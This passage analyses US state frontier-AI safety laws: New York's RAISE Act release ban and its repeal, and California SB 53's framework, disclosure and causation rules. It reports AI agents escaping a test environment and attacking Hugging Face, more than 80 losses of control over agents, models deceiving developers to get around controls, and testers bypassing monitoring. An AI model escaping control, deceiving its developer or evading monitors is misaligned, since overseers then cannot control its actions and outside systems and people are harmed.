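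The act's safety and security protocol was less demanding on this point. It had to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm, and a developer could do that without reducing the risk to a reasonable level. But the protocol also had to explain how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, the question on which the ban depended. The developer had to keep its test results while it deployed the model and for five years afterward.

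### What "unreasonable" would have meant

Neither bill defined "unreasonable risk" or gave a probability above which a risk became unreasonable. A court would have had to take the meaning from elsewhere in American law, where the phrase is common.

#### Whether benefits would count

In negligence law, a risk is generally unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the conduct that creates it. Courts have read the phrase similarly in some safety statutes. In 1991, a federal appeals court threw out most of a national ban on asbestos, partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had not properly weighed the ban's costs against its benefits. In 2016, Congress amended that law to require the agency to decide whether a chemical posed an unreasonable risk without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk. New York's legislators could have excluded benefits in a similar way but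 did not, so a court would probably have considered a model's benefits.

A commenter on thezvi's guide to SB 1047 feared that the bill would make any capable model illegal if users could trick it into ignoring its safeguards, even if the model did society more good than harm, because so much existing software is insecure enough for a good coding model to exploit. Counting a model's benefits would partly answer this worry, because its usefulness to the programmers who would repair that software would weigh in favour of release.

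A developer could not have justified releasing a model just by showing that it did more good than harm overall. Suppose a model helps doctors save 50 lives a year but also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. That risk averages out to 10 deaths a year, so releasing the model looks worthwhile. Now suppose the developer could block a narrow set of biology questions, which would prevent an average of nine of those deaths a year but lead doctors to save two fewer lives. Releasing the model without the block would be unreasonable, because the developer could have kept nearly all the benefit at a tenth of the risk.

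Real developers don't have such figures, and a court might have given a disaster more weight than its expected number of deaths. A model may also endanger people who don't benefit from it. A judge could reasonably be less willing to accept a small chance of an epidemic for faster software development than for medical treatment.

Uncertainty could itself have made a risk unreasonable, so a developer could not have treated a danger as small merely because nobody had proved it large. Suppose half of the experts a developer consults put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one in a million and the other half put it at one in a thousand. A developer with no reason to prefer either group would average the two estimates and get about one in two thousand, which is much closer to the higher estimate.

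#### Whose judgement governed

Under New York's RAISE Act, the attorney general could bring a civil action, but a court would have decided whether the developer had broken the ban. The act gave the attorney general no power to write rules defining "unreasonable risk", approve models or block a release by order. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* therefore misdescribed the act's legal effect when it objected that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to determine what counted as an unreasonable risk.

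The objection is more convincing as a description of what would have happened in practice. A company may prefer to change its plans rather than fight a lawsuit over an undefined phrase that no court has yet interpreted, especially if the suit seeks to take its main product off the market. The attorney general's opinion of a model could therefore have mattered a great deal without being legally binding.

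The developer's own opinion would not have been decisive either. Other provisions of the act expressly made a developer's judgement or knowledge relevant. The cost of computing power was the cost "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training", and the clause on false statements applied only to a developer that made them knowingly. The ban had no such wording, so a developer that sincerely but unreasonably believed its model was safe could have broken it.

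It is less clear what information the court would have used. Risk is about what might happen, so a catastrophe would not by itself have shown that the model was too dangerous to release. The ban depended on whether deploying the model "would create" an unreasonable risk, which suggests judging the risk as of the time of deployment. The better reading is that a court would have considered what was known then and what the developer would have discovered if it had looked properly, because otherwise a company could have made its model lawful by not testing it.

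On this reading, a serious danger that no competent tester could have found would therefore not have made the original release unlawful. A court might instead have given weight to the absence of the words "reasonable care" and held the developer responsible for any danger that existed. That stricter reading is possible, but it comes close to requiring developers to guarantee safety, and a legislature that wanted such a guarantee would probably have avoided the word "unreasonable".

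### How New York dropped the ban

The legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 but did not send it to Governor Hochul until 9 December, according to *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, from the bill tracker PRIA. Supporters and critics therefore had six months to press their case. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reported that supporters called the bill a necessary guardrail, while critics warned that it could slow innovation and fracture national policy.

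Two days after the bill reached Hochul, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hindered a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order strengthened the argument for a milder law, though the timing alone does not show that it changed Hochul's mind.

Hochul signed the act on 19 December, after agreeing with legislators on how they would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes the reason she gave in a memorandum that day: the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity".

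That criticism of "unreasonable risk" is fair, but legislators could have addressed it without deleting the ban. They could have listed factors for courts to consider, as California had done for reasonable care, or stated whether benefits counted. New York's wish to match California better explains the deletion, since SB 53 had no release ban.

State senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the original act, introduced its replacement, S8828, on 8 January 2026. The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the original article, including the ban and the safeguards duty, and replaced it with duties to publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and report on models truthfully. Its legislative findings kept some of the older approach by mentioning developers "taking due care", as do the findings in the July 2025 text of SB 53. Findings can help a court interpret a law, but they impose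 no duties on developers.

The replacement no longer bans the release of models that are too dangerous, but it does contain a different ban. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement, which covers matters such as its ownership and contact details, and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

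### Whether the ban was ever in force

Going by the dates, the ban appears to have been in force for eight days, but most accounts of the change give the impression that it never took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, for example, describes enforcement as delayed until January 2027.

The original act was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the 90th day after it became law. S8828 passed the Assembly on 11 March, in time to prevent this, but did not reach Hochul until 20 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. She signed it on 27 March, when the ban had been in effect for eight days.

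S8828 then changed the original act's start date to 1 January 2027, in a section that took effect immediately. Another section, which repeals the old article and adds the new one, takes effect on the same date as the original act, so it also moved to 1 January 2027. The old article is therefore due to come back into effect and be repealed on the same day, leaving no time to enforce it.

The drafters evidently expected Hochul to sign before 19 March, in which case the original act would never have taken effect. S8828 does not expressly make the new start date retroactive. A court might still have inferred retroactivity from the amendment's purpose, but on the plainest reading, the ban applied from 19 March until Hochul signed S8828 on 27 March and has not applied since.

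The ban was unlikely to be enforced during those eight days. Atleson told the Cybersecurity Law Report before the deadline that he did not think anybody in New York's government was "treating that date as real", and he called the signed version a placeholder. Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine expected most companies not to put much effort into complying with a text that was about to change. A developer that released a dangerous model in that period would in theory have broken the law, because repealing or postponing a law does not normally cancel existing liability. But the state would have had to sue over a ban it had already agreed to remove.

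### Arguments about the ban

Supporters of a release ban can argue that disclosure rules alone would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model reliably guides novices through making a pathogen. The company publishes an accurate summary of the results, follows a framework that allows release anyway, and puts the model on sale. If the law requires only disclosure and compliance with the company's own framework, the company has not violated it, and the state has no power under that law to stop the release. Under a ban, the attorney general could use the company's summary as evidence when asking a judge to stop it.

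Having to publish such a summary would probably stop a company from releasing the model when the result is this stark, because customers, investors and the press would punish it. Disclosure is less likely to prevent release when the result takes an expert to interpret, or when the company is losing to its rivals and has little reputation left to protect. Ordinary negligence law might make the company pay damages, but only after an attack.

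A ban can also influence a company's decisions without any lawsuit. A safety researcher who wants to delay a launch can tell managers that launching would be illegal, which is harder to dismiss than a warning that it would be unwise. This effect would be strongest when the evidence is clear, since the company's lawyers could argue either side when it is mixed.

The most serious objection to the ban is that it was vague. A developer could spend months on testing and still not know whether a court would call the remaining risk unreasonable, and the RAISE Act offered no set of steps that guaranteed compliance. Although American law uses the phrase "unreasonable risk" widely and businesses operate under it, companies in other fields can look to decades of court decisions or to detailed rules from a regulator, and frontier AI had neither. The amended act creates an office in New York's Department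 of Financial Services with the power to write regulations. Such an office could have explained what made a risk unreasonable, but the same amendment removed the ban.

Critics could also object that hindsight would bias judges and juries. Once a model has helped someone kill hundreds of people, a warning sign that looked minor among thousands of test results will seem obvious. This problem would not have arisen if the attorney general had sued before any harm occurred. The act's requirement to keep detailed test records would also have helped, because the developer could have shown what it knew and when. But hindsight could still have affected how people read those records, so a developer would have had reason to worry.

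The objection that the ban conflicted with California's law is weaker than it sounds, because a company could have obeyed both laws by publishing what California required and withholding any model that New York's ban covered. Atleson described New York's safeguards obligations as "fundamentally different" from transparency requirements, but also thought that a company complying with California's law would not find it too difficult to comply with the signed RAISE Act. These views are compatible because the two laws would have required similar paperwork for most models, and the ban would have mattered only for a model dangerous enough to trigger it.

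In that case, however, New York would in effect have been deciding for the whole country. The act applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a company could have withheld a model there and sold it elsewhere, but few would want to give up that market. Bradford Newman, a partner at the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that the largest developers would have to follow the strictest state's rules unless they chose to leave. Congress had not made this decision, though critics may reasonably think that a decision with such wide effects belongs to it. Dropping the ban did not protect New York from a federal challenge. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the amended act and California's law possible prime targets, though neither has a release ban.

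## Truthfulness duties: what SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require instead

SB 53 lets a large frontier developer release a model it considers dangerous, as long as it has published a plan for managing the danger, follows that plan, and tells the truth about the danger and the plan. The act took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act will impose most of the same duties a year later.

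### What developers must write, publish and follow

The main document SB 53 requires is the frontier AI framework. A large frontier developer must write one, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, as reproduced by AGORA). The duty to comply matters most because it makes a company's own plan legally binding.

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models its own staff use. The company must review the framework at least once a year.

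Every frontier developer, large or small, must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified one. Deploying a model means making it available to others, so a model that stays inside the company needs no report. A smaller developer's report need only give the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions, the company's website and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments under its framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model.

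A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and the public has no right to see them. A developer that made no assessment would have nothing to send. But its framework must explain how it assesses these risks, and a developer that skipped an assessment required by its framework would violate its duty to follow that framework.

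| Duty under SB 53 | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a framework | | ✓ |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | ✓ | |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and results | | ✓ |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | | ✓ |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | ✓ | |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | ✓ | |
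| Make no such statement about following the framework | | ✓ |

A developer may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### The false-statement clause

SB 53 does not define "statement", and the clause is not limited to the documents the act requires. An interview with the chief executive, a sales presentation or testimony to a legislative committee could all count. But the clause covers a much narrower range of subjects. A company's false claim that its chatbot is suitable for children may break other laws but not this one, because the claim has nothing to do with mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

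Opinions are harder to classify. "We believe this model is safe to release" is a claim about what the company thinks, and it could be sincere even if the model is dangerous. In cases about statements to investors, American courts have held that a statement of opinion can be misleading if the speaker doesn't hold the opinion or leaves out facts that undermine the basis a listener would expect it to have. A California court could apply the same reasoning to SB 53.

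The word "materially" excludes errors that don't matter. If outside testers make 20 attempts to get past a new model's monitoring system and three succeed, a company that reports 21 attempts has made a trivial mistake. Reporting that the testers never got past the monitoring would be materially false. Reporting only that the monitoring "stopped 17 attacks" would be true but misleading, since readers would assume it had stopped every attack.

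A fact is generally material to investors if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. SB 53 does not specify whose judgment counts in the same way. A result that alarms a biosecurity official may not matter to someone who uses the model to write emails, so the choice of audience could decide a case. The act's findings mention giving accurate information to "the government and the public", which suggests that a statement could be material if it would matter to either.

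The clause does not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose the company in the example reports no successful attacks because a software fault deleted three entries from the testers' log. If it believed the log and had checked it in the usual way, the exception probably covers the error. If an engineer had warned managers about missing entries and they never checked, their belief might have been honest, but it was hardly reasonable. SB 53 can therefore apply to careless false statements as well as lies, while the original RAISE Act covered only false statements that a developer made knowingly.

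Wiener added the exception in September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists it among the changes meant to address opposition. But there is also a good argument for it. Frontier model tests often turn out to have missed something, so a developer penalized for every important error, however careful it had been, would have had a strong reason to say as little as possible.

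This exception brought a version of reasonable care back into California's law, but only for what developers say about risk, not for how they build or release models. It also doesn't excuse a company that fails to follow its framework. A developer that missed a promised test, but sincerely and reasonably believes it ran them all, may avoid liability under the false-statement clause and still breach the duty to comply.

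### How a developer could report a serious risk and release the model

Suppose the model in the example is very good at finding flaws in industrial software. The company's framework requires account monitoring before a model with this ability is released, and a committee of senior executives must then decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company installs the monitoring. It estimates that someone who got past it could use the model to attack a power grid and cause more than $1 billion in damage. The committee considers the three successful attempts and votes to release the model.

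On the day of the release, the company publishes a report that includes the estimate, the three failures and the testers' role. It has followed its framework, published its results on time and said nothing false. The release therefore complies with SB 53, even if every outside expert thinks the committee decided badly. The company would have broken the law if the committee had never met, or if the report had concealed the three failures.

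A milder case occurred in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model was the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its internal risk scale. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. As a precaution, OpenAI released it with extra safeguards, such as automated monitoring and restricted access to its advanced capabilities.

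### New York's version

The amended RAISE Act has the same basic design as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical, so a developer should be able to use one set of documents for both. According to Cooley, the laws differ mainly in how the state supervises developers.

| | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
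|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to make rules | Narrow | Broad, including further reporting or publication requirements |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protections specific to frontier AI | Yes | No |
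| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempts accredited New York institutions doing academic research |

New York's choice of regulator could be the most important difference. The Department of Financial Services already handles cyber incident reports from the companies it regulates, and Cooley describes it as an active regulator. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the department's new office will enforce some of the act's duties against large developers, and the state's attorney general will enforce others.

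California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power to add duties. It can designate federal incident-reporting standards that developers may follow instead of the state's own, but the Legislature would have to act to make developers publish more. New York's office could plausibly require every developer to report test results in the same format, or to publish its reasons for each release, a requirement that California legislators removed from SB 53. It would have a weaker legal basis for banning unsafe releases by regulation, because New York's legislature repealed such a ban when it created the office.

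The lack of whistleblower protections matters because the law depends on honesty, and a company's employees are the people most likely to know that its report is false. New York's original act had protected employees and contractors.

### Complaints and lawsuits so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had done what its documents promised, so a developer could win or lose such a case whether or not its model was safe.

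A much larger dispute began in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited human direction) escaped from a test environment. For roughly two and a half days, they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

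Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) accuses the company of assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 addresses such wrongs, but the complaint's title page cites older laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law.

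One possible reason is that the older laws cover more. SB 53 bans false statements only about catastrophic risk and compliance with frameworks, and the attackers accessed just five of Hugging Face's customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state could argue that the attack revealed a far greater danger, but the Unfair Competition Law doesn't require it to. The older laws also let the state challenge OpenAI's conduct directly. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the nuisance claim as an argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. That is close to a test of whether the risk was unreasonable, which SB 53 doesn't include.

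No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and had strengthened its safeguards.

Four days before the state sued, a group of non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The title of their complaint also cites the Unfair Competition Law but not SB 53. California apparently had not imposed a penalty under SB 53 by then, so the meaning of the law's main terms remained untested.

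### Whether silence is safer than candour

A company cannot make a false statement about a danger it doesn't mention. If it looks hard for dangers, it will find more of them, and each finding is another thing to report, possibly get wrong, and later face in court.

The non-profits' case shows how opponents can use candour against a developer. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of about a 25% chance that AI will go very badly, and a warning in Anthropic's share-offering filing that a catastrophe could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. SB 53's good-faith exception would not protect a company from this use of its statements, since it applies only to claims that the statements were false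 or misleading.

According to Xinhua, Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 losses of control over its agents but had publicly disclosed only 27. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report most of the others even to the state, because a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An incident can also qualify without injury if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's cases might fit that description. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025 that legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

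Supporters of disclosure have a good reply where the law requires a company to disclose information. A large developer must summarise the assessments it carries out under its framework, and a summary that omits the worst result would be misleading. An employee who knows about the omission can report it to the Attorney General with legal protection if their job involves dealing with the risk of safety incidents.

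The reply is weaker for near misses and for research that the framework doesn't call for. If a team runs an extra experiment out of curiosity and gets an alarming result, the company may be able to keep it private, as long as it doesn't deny knowing of any such problem. It can also discourage the team from running such experiments. Under SB 1047's reasonable care standard, failing to investigate would itself have counted against the company.

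OpenAI has since asked California to close part of this gap. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model bypassing another organisation's security controls and compromising its confidential information. Monitoring would help developers notice incidents they might otherwise miss, but the state or the public would learn of them only if the law also required developers to report them.

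### A standard that the developer writes

SB 53 specifies which subjects developers must cover but not how safe they must be. A company that promises to have three independent laboratories test every model will break the law if it uses two, while one that promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate" will find it hard to break its promise.

The act sets a low minimum for what a framework must contain. It defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a page stating that the company does none of these things would not qualify. Beyond that, the act relies on comparison. Once every large developer has published a framework, researchers and customers can see which companies promise less, and a company with an unusually weak plan may have to explain it to them. This approach also avoids writing a standard into law while experts still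 disagree about which tests work.

Plans can be compared only if they are specific enough, and SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's rule that developers state their protocols' requirements objectively. SB 53's penalties may even encourage vagueness, since lawyers will prefer a promise that nobody can prove their client broke.

### A standard that the developer can rewrite

A developer can change a framework it finds inconvenient. If the change is material, SB 53 requires the developer to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not have to get permission or show that the new version is as protective as the old one.

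The 30-day period may also let a company release a model under a weakened framework before publishing the change. For example, it could weaken the framework on 1 March, release the model on 10 March, and publish the change on 31 March. Because the act requires a developer to publish the framework it complies with, the better reading is that the old version binds the company until it publishes the new one. But the text doesn't make this explicit, and the company could argue that the 30 days would otherwise be pointless.

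A company can make major changes to its own safety policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge had mattered most in a close race, when pausing would hurt the company most.

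SB 53's rule on changes applies only to the framework that a company publishes under the act. A company can put more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy and drop them later without justifying the change to the state, though in the meantime it must not mislead people about how it manages catastrophic risk. A cautious legal department would probably advise this arrangement.

Letting companies revise their policies is useful. Anthropic found many ambiguities in its own policy when it first applied it, and a company that could never weaken a commitment would probably make fewer commitments. A company must also justify a change, which exposes it to criticism, and the justification must be truthful. If a company claims that new research made a test unnecessary when it actually dropped the test to meet a launch date, it may have made a misleading statement about how it manages risk.

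A company complies with SB 53 if it openly lowers its standard and then follows the new one, whereas under SB 1047 its revised protocol would still have had to meet the standard set in the bill.

### How this compares with Anthropic's 2024 proposal

SB 53 adopts nearly all the honesty duties Anthropic proposed in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047. It leaves out the liability Anthropic paired with them, under which a company whose weak safety plan contributed to a catastrophe would have shared responsibility for the harm.

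This changes a company's incentive to write a strong plan. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company that promised little would have faced little trouble until a disaster, and then potentially enormous claims because its plan was weak. Under SB 53 alone, the same company has less to fear than a rival that promises more and falls short. Victims could still sue for negligence and use the company's framework as evidence, but they would first have to convince a court that the company owed them a duty to prevent someone else's attack.

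## How closely a model must be tied to the harm

SB 1047, the RAISE Act and SB 53 all define severe harm partly by how much a model contributes to it, which affects what a developer has to test. If a law covers any harm a model helps someone cause, the developer mainly needs to know whether the model gives correct answers to dangerous questions. If a law covers only harms that would be much harder to cause without the model, the developer also needs to know what the same person could do with a search engine, another AI model or a hired expert.

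Suppose an attacker with no laboratory training gives a model forty published virology papers. The model reconciles them, fills in missing steps, and writes a previously unpublished protocol that the attacker can use to make a dangerous virus. The laws use different words to connect a model to a harm, and whether the developer had to prepare for this attack depends on that wording.

### Causation in injury law

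Under the simplest legal test, but-for causation, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without the act. If a watchman forgets to lock a warehouse but the thieves would have broken down the door anyway, his mistake is not a but-for cause of the theft.

The but-for test gives a strange result when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Neither fire is a but-for cause, because the other would have destroyed the house by itself. Courts avoid this result by treating each fire as a cause if it was a "substantial factor" in the damage. California's standard jury instructions describe a substantial factor as more than a remote or trivial one, although conduct usually doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it.

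Frontier models raise a similar problem. If either of two rival models could have written the virology protocol, the developer of the one the attacker used can claim that the attacker would otherwise have used the other. This argument is harder to dismiss than it was with the fires, because the attacker used only one model. But a law that accepted it would let every developer use its rivals' dangerous models as an excuse for its own.

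Injury law also has rules about intervening actors, people whose own choices come between a careless act and the injury. A stranger's crime often relieves the careless person of responsibility, but usually not if the crime was foreseeable. A landlord who ignores a broken front-door lock after several burglaries may be liable for the next one. A developer whose model helps a terrorist is in roughly the same position as the landlord.

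### How SB 1047's wording changed

The February 2024 text of California's SB 1047 applied to a model's ability to enable harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The developer had to compare its model with everything else an attacker might use, including libraries, search engines, smaller AI models and human experts. A virologist could probably write a better protocol than the model, but the attacker would first have to find one willing to help. The comparison excluded all covered models, so a developer could not argue that a rival's covered model offered the same help.

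By 5 June, the comparison excluded only covered models without a limited duty exemption, as the deleted wording in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) shows. Developers could therefore consider any help that exempt models already gave. This would have made little difference in the virology example, since a model able to write the protocol should not have qualified for an exemption.

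The committee then removed the comparison. Its amendments, which entered the bill on 20 June according to the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), defined critical harm as a listed harm "caused or enabled by" a covered model or a derivative. The committee did not define "enable", which can mean either "make possible" or "make easier". Only the second meaning would include an attacker who could have caused the harm without the model.

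The final text covered harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model. Nathan Calvin explained the change in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* with the example of an attacker who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. If the attacker could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily, and the original model did not help, the original model's developer has not materially enabled the harm. "Materially" therefore restored the requirement for a minimum level of help, which the bill had contained in February and lost in June. Unlike the February text, the final text did not specify what to compare the model with.

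The release ban also changed. In June, it applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The final text replaced those words with "will cause or materially enable." A model can be capable of helping with an attack that nobody is likely to attempt, so "will" made the likelihood of an attack more clearly relevant.

#### The word missing from the testing clause

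In the final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature added "materially" to the clauses on reasonable care, safeguards and release, but left "causing or enabling a critical harm" in the clause on testing procedures. Courts often presume that different words in a statute have different meanings. The state could therefore have argued that developers had to test whether a model could give even trivial help in causing a critical harm.

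This probably mattered very little. The tests concerned critical harms, which by definition a covered model had to have caused or materially enabled, though not necessarily the model being tested. Suppose an attacker uses one company's model to write the virology protocol and another company's model to translate it. The first model materially enabled the harm, while the second helped only slightly. Read literally, the testing requirement covered the second model's slight help, although the company's duty of care did not require it to prevent that help. Testing for slight help is still sensible, because a developer cannot tell whether its model's help is material until it has measured it.

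### New York's rule on human attackers

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, also used "caused or materially enabled". The copy in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) contains an additional rule for harm inflicted by an intervening human actor. Such a harm counted only if:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about;
- the attacker's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities;
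- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct.

In the virology example, the model's protocol looks like a substantial factor because the attacker could not have written it alone. Foreseeability is less certain. Releasing a model to millions of people might create a 1 in 1,000 chance of a biological attack, which is alarming but not "probable" in everyday English. If a court had read "probable" that way, the release ban would rarely have applied to biological weapons, although they were among the first dangers the act listed. A court would more likely have required only that the attack be the kind of misuse a developer should expect.

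The condition on prevention could have helped the developer of a model that nobody knew how to make safe. The developer could have argued that no design or safeguard would have stopped the attacker, so the deaths were not a critical harm and the release ban did not apply. The best reply is that a safety protocol can include a decision not to release the model. If that reply failed, the act would have placed the weakest limits on the models that were hardest to control.

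### "Materially contribute"

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both that the risk be "material" and that the developer's activities "materially contribute" to the harm. The first requirement concerns the size of the risk, and the second concerns how much those activities add to the harm. A model could meet only one of them, for example by greatly helping with a very unlikely attack or slightly helping with a likely one.

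The phrase does not require the model to be the main cause or to make the attack possible. If the attacker in the virology example could have written the protocol alone in three years but needed only a week with the model, the model probably contributed materially. A court that applied a strict but-for test might disagree, because the attack would eventually have happened anyway.

For CBRN weapons, the text that AGORA reproduces also requires "expert-level assistance" from the model. Suppose a model explains virology only as well as a good undergraduate, but that is enough for a patient attacker to make a crude weapon. The model's contribution may be material, but this part of the definition would not cover it. Reconciling forty papers and supplying their missing steps sounds much more like expert work.

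New York adopted the same wording after Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless legislators replaced its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, no longer contains the rule on intervening actors. It preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for a harm, but doesn't guarantee that the argument will succeed.

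### How large the harm must be

The amount of harm a law requires also affects which causal links a developer has to investigate. These thresholds changed along with the causal wording:

| Text | Link between model and harm | People harmed | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" | Mass casualties, for CBRN weapons | $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes |
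| SB 1047, June 2024 | "caused or enabled" | Mass casualties | $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes |
| SB 1047, as passed | "caused or materially enabled" | Mass casualties | $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes |
| RAISE Act, as passed | "caused or materially enabled", with the rule on human attackers | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | "materially contribute" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion |

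In the February version of SB 1047, the clauses on cyberattacks and autonomous crimes measured harm only in money. An attack that cut power to hospitals and killed 300 people, but caused less than $500 million in damage, could have counted only under the catch-all for threats of comparable severity. The June amendments added "mass casualties" to both clauses, but the bill never defined the term.

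The February clause on autonomous conduct covered anything that would violate California's Penal Code if a person did it. By June, the conduct had to be a serious or violent felony. The final text covered crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, but only if the model acted with limited human oversight. It also narrowed the cyberattack clause to require that a model carry out the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it. General advice on finding software flaws would probably not have met that clause, even if it materially helped the attacker.

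New York's amendments weakened the RAISE Act in most respects but lowered its casualty threshold. If the virology attack killed 60 people and seriously injured nobody else, it would fall below the original threshold but meet the amended one. However, the amended act and SB 53 require the harm to arise from a single incident. If the attacker released the virus in three cities over several months and killed 25 people in each, a developer could argue that these were three incidents, each below the threshold. Both laws also exclude losses in share value, so a market crash after an attack would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

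### What the definitions exclude

#### Public information

The February text had no exclusion for public information, but its comparison had much the same effect, because an attack is not much more difficult without a model if the attacker can find the same information in a library. When the Assembly committee removed the comparison in June, it added an exclusion for harms from information that was "otherwise publicly accessible".

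That exclusion could plausibly be read two ways in the virology example. The developer could have argued that every fact in the protocol came from a published paper, and the state could have replied that the model's output was the finished protocol, which nobody had published.

The August text favoured the state. It excluded only information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. Calvin wrote that expert synthesis of obscure virology papers to assemble and release a bioweapon would count as a critical harm. The text is less clear than he suggests, because an ordinary person can download a paper without understanding it. His reading works if "information" means the assembled protocol, which an ordinary person could not get elsewhere.

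SB 53 excludes information publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Forty scattered papers are not substantially similar in form to one usable protocol, so the virology example is still covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this exclusion among the changes meant to address opposition to the bill.

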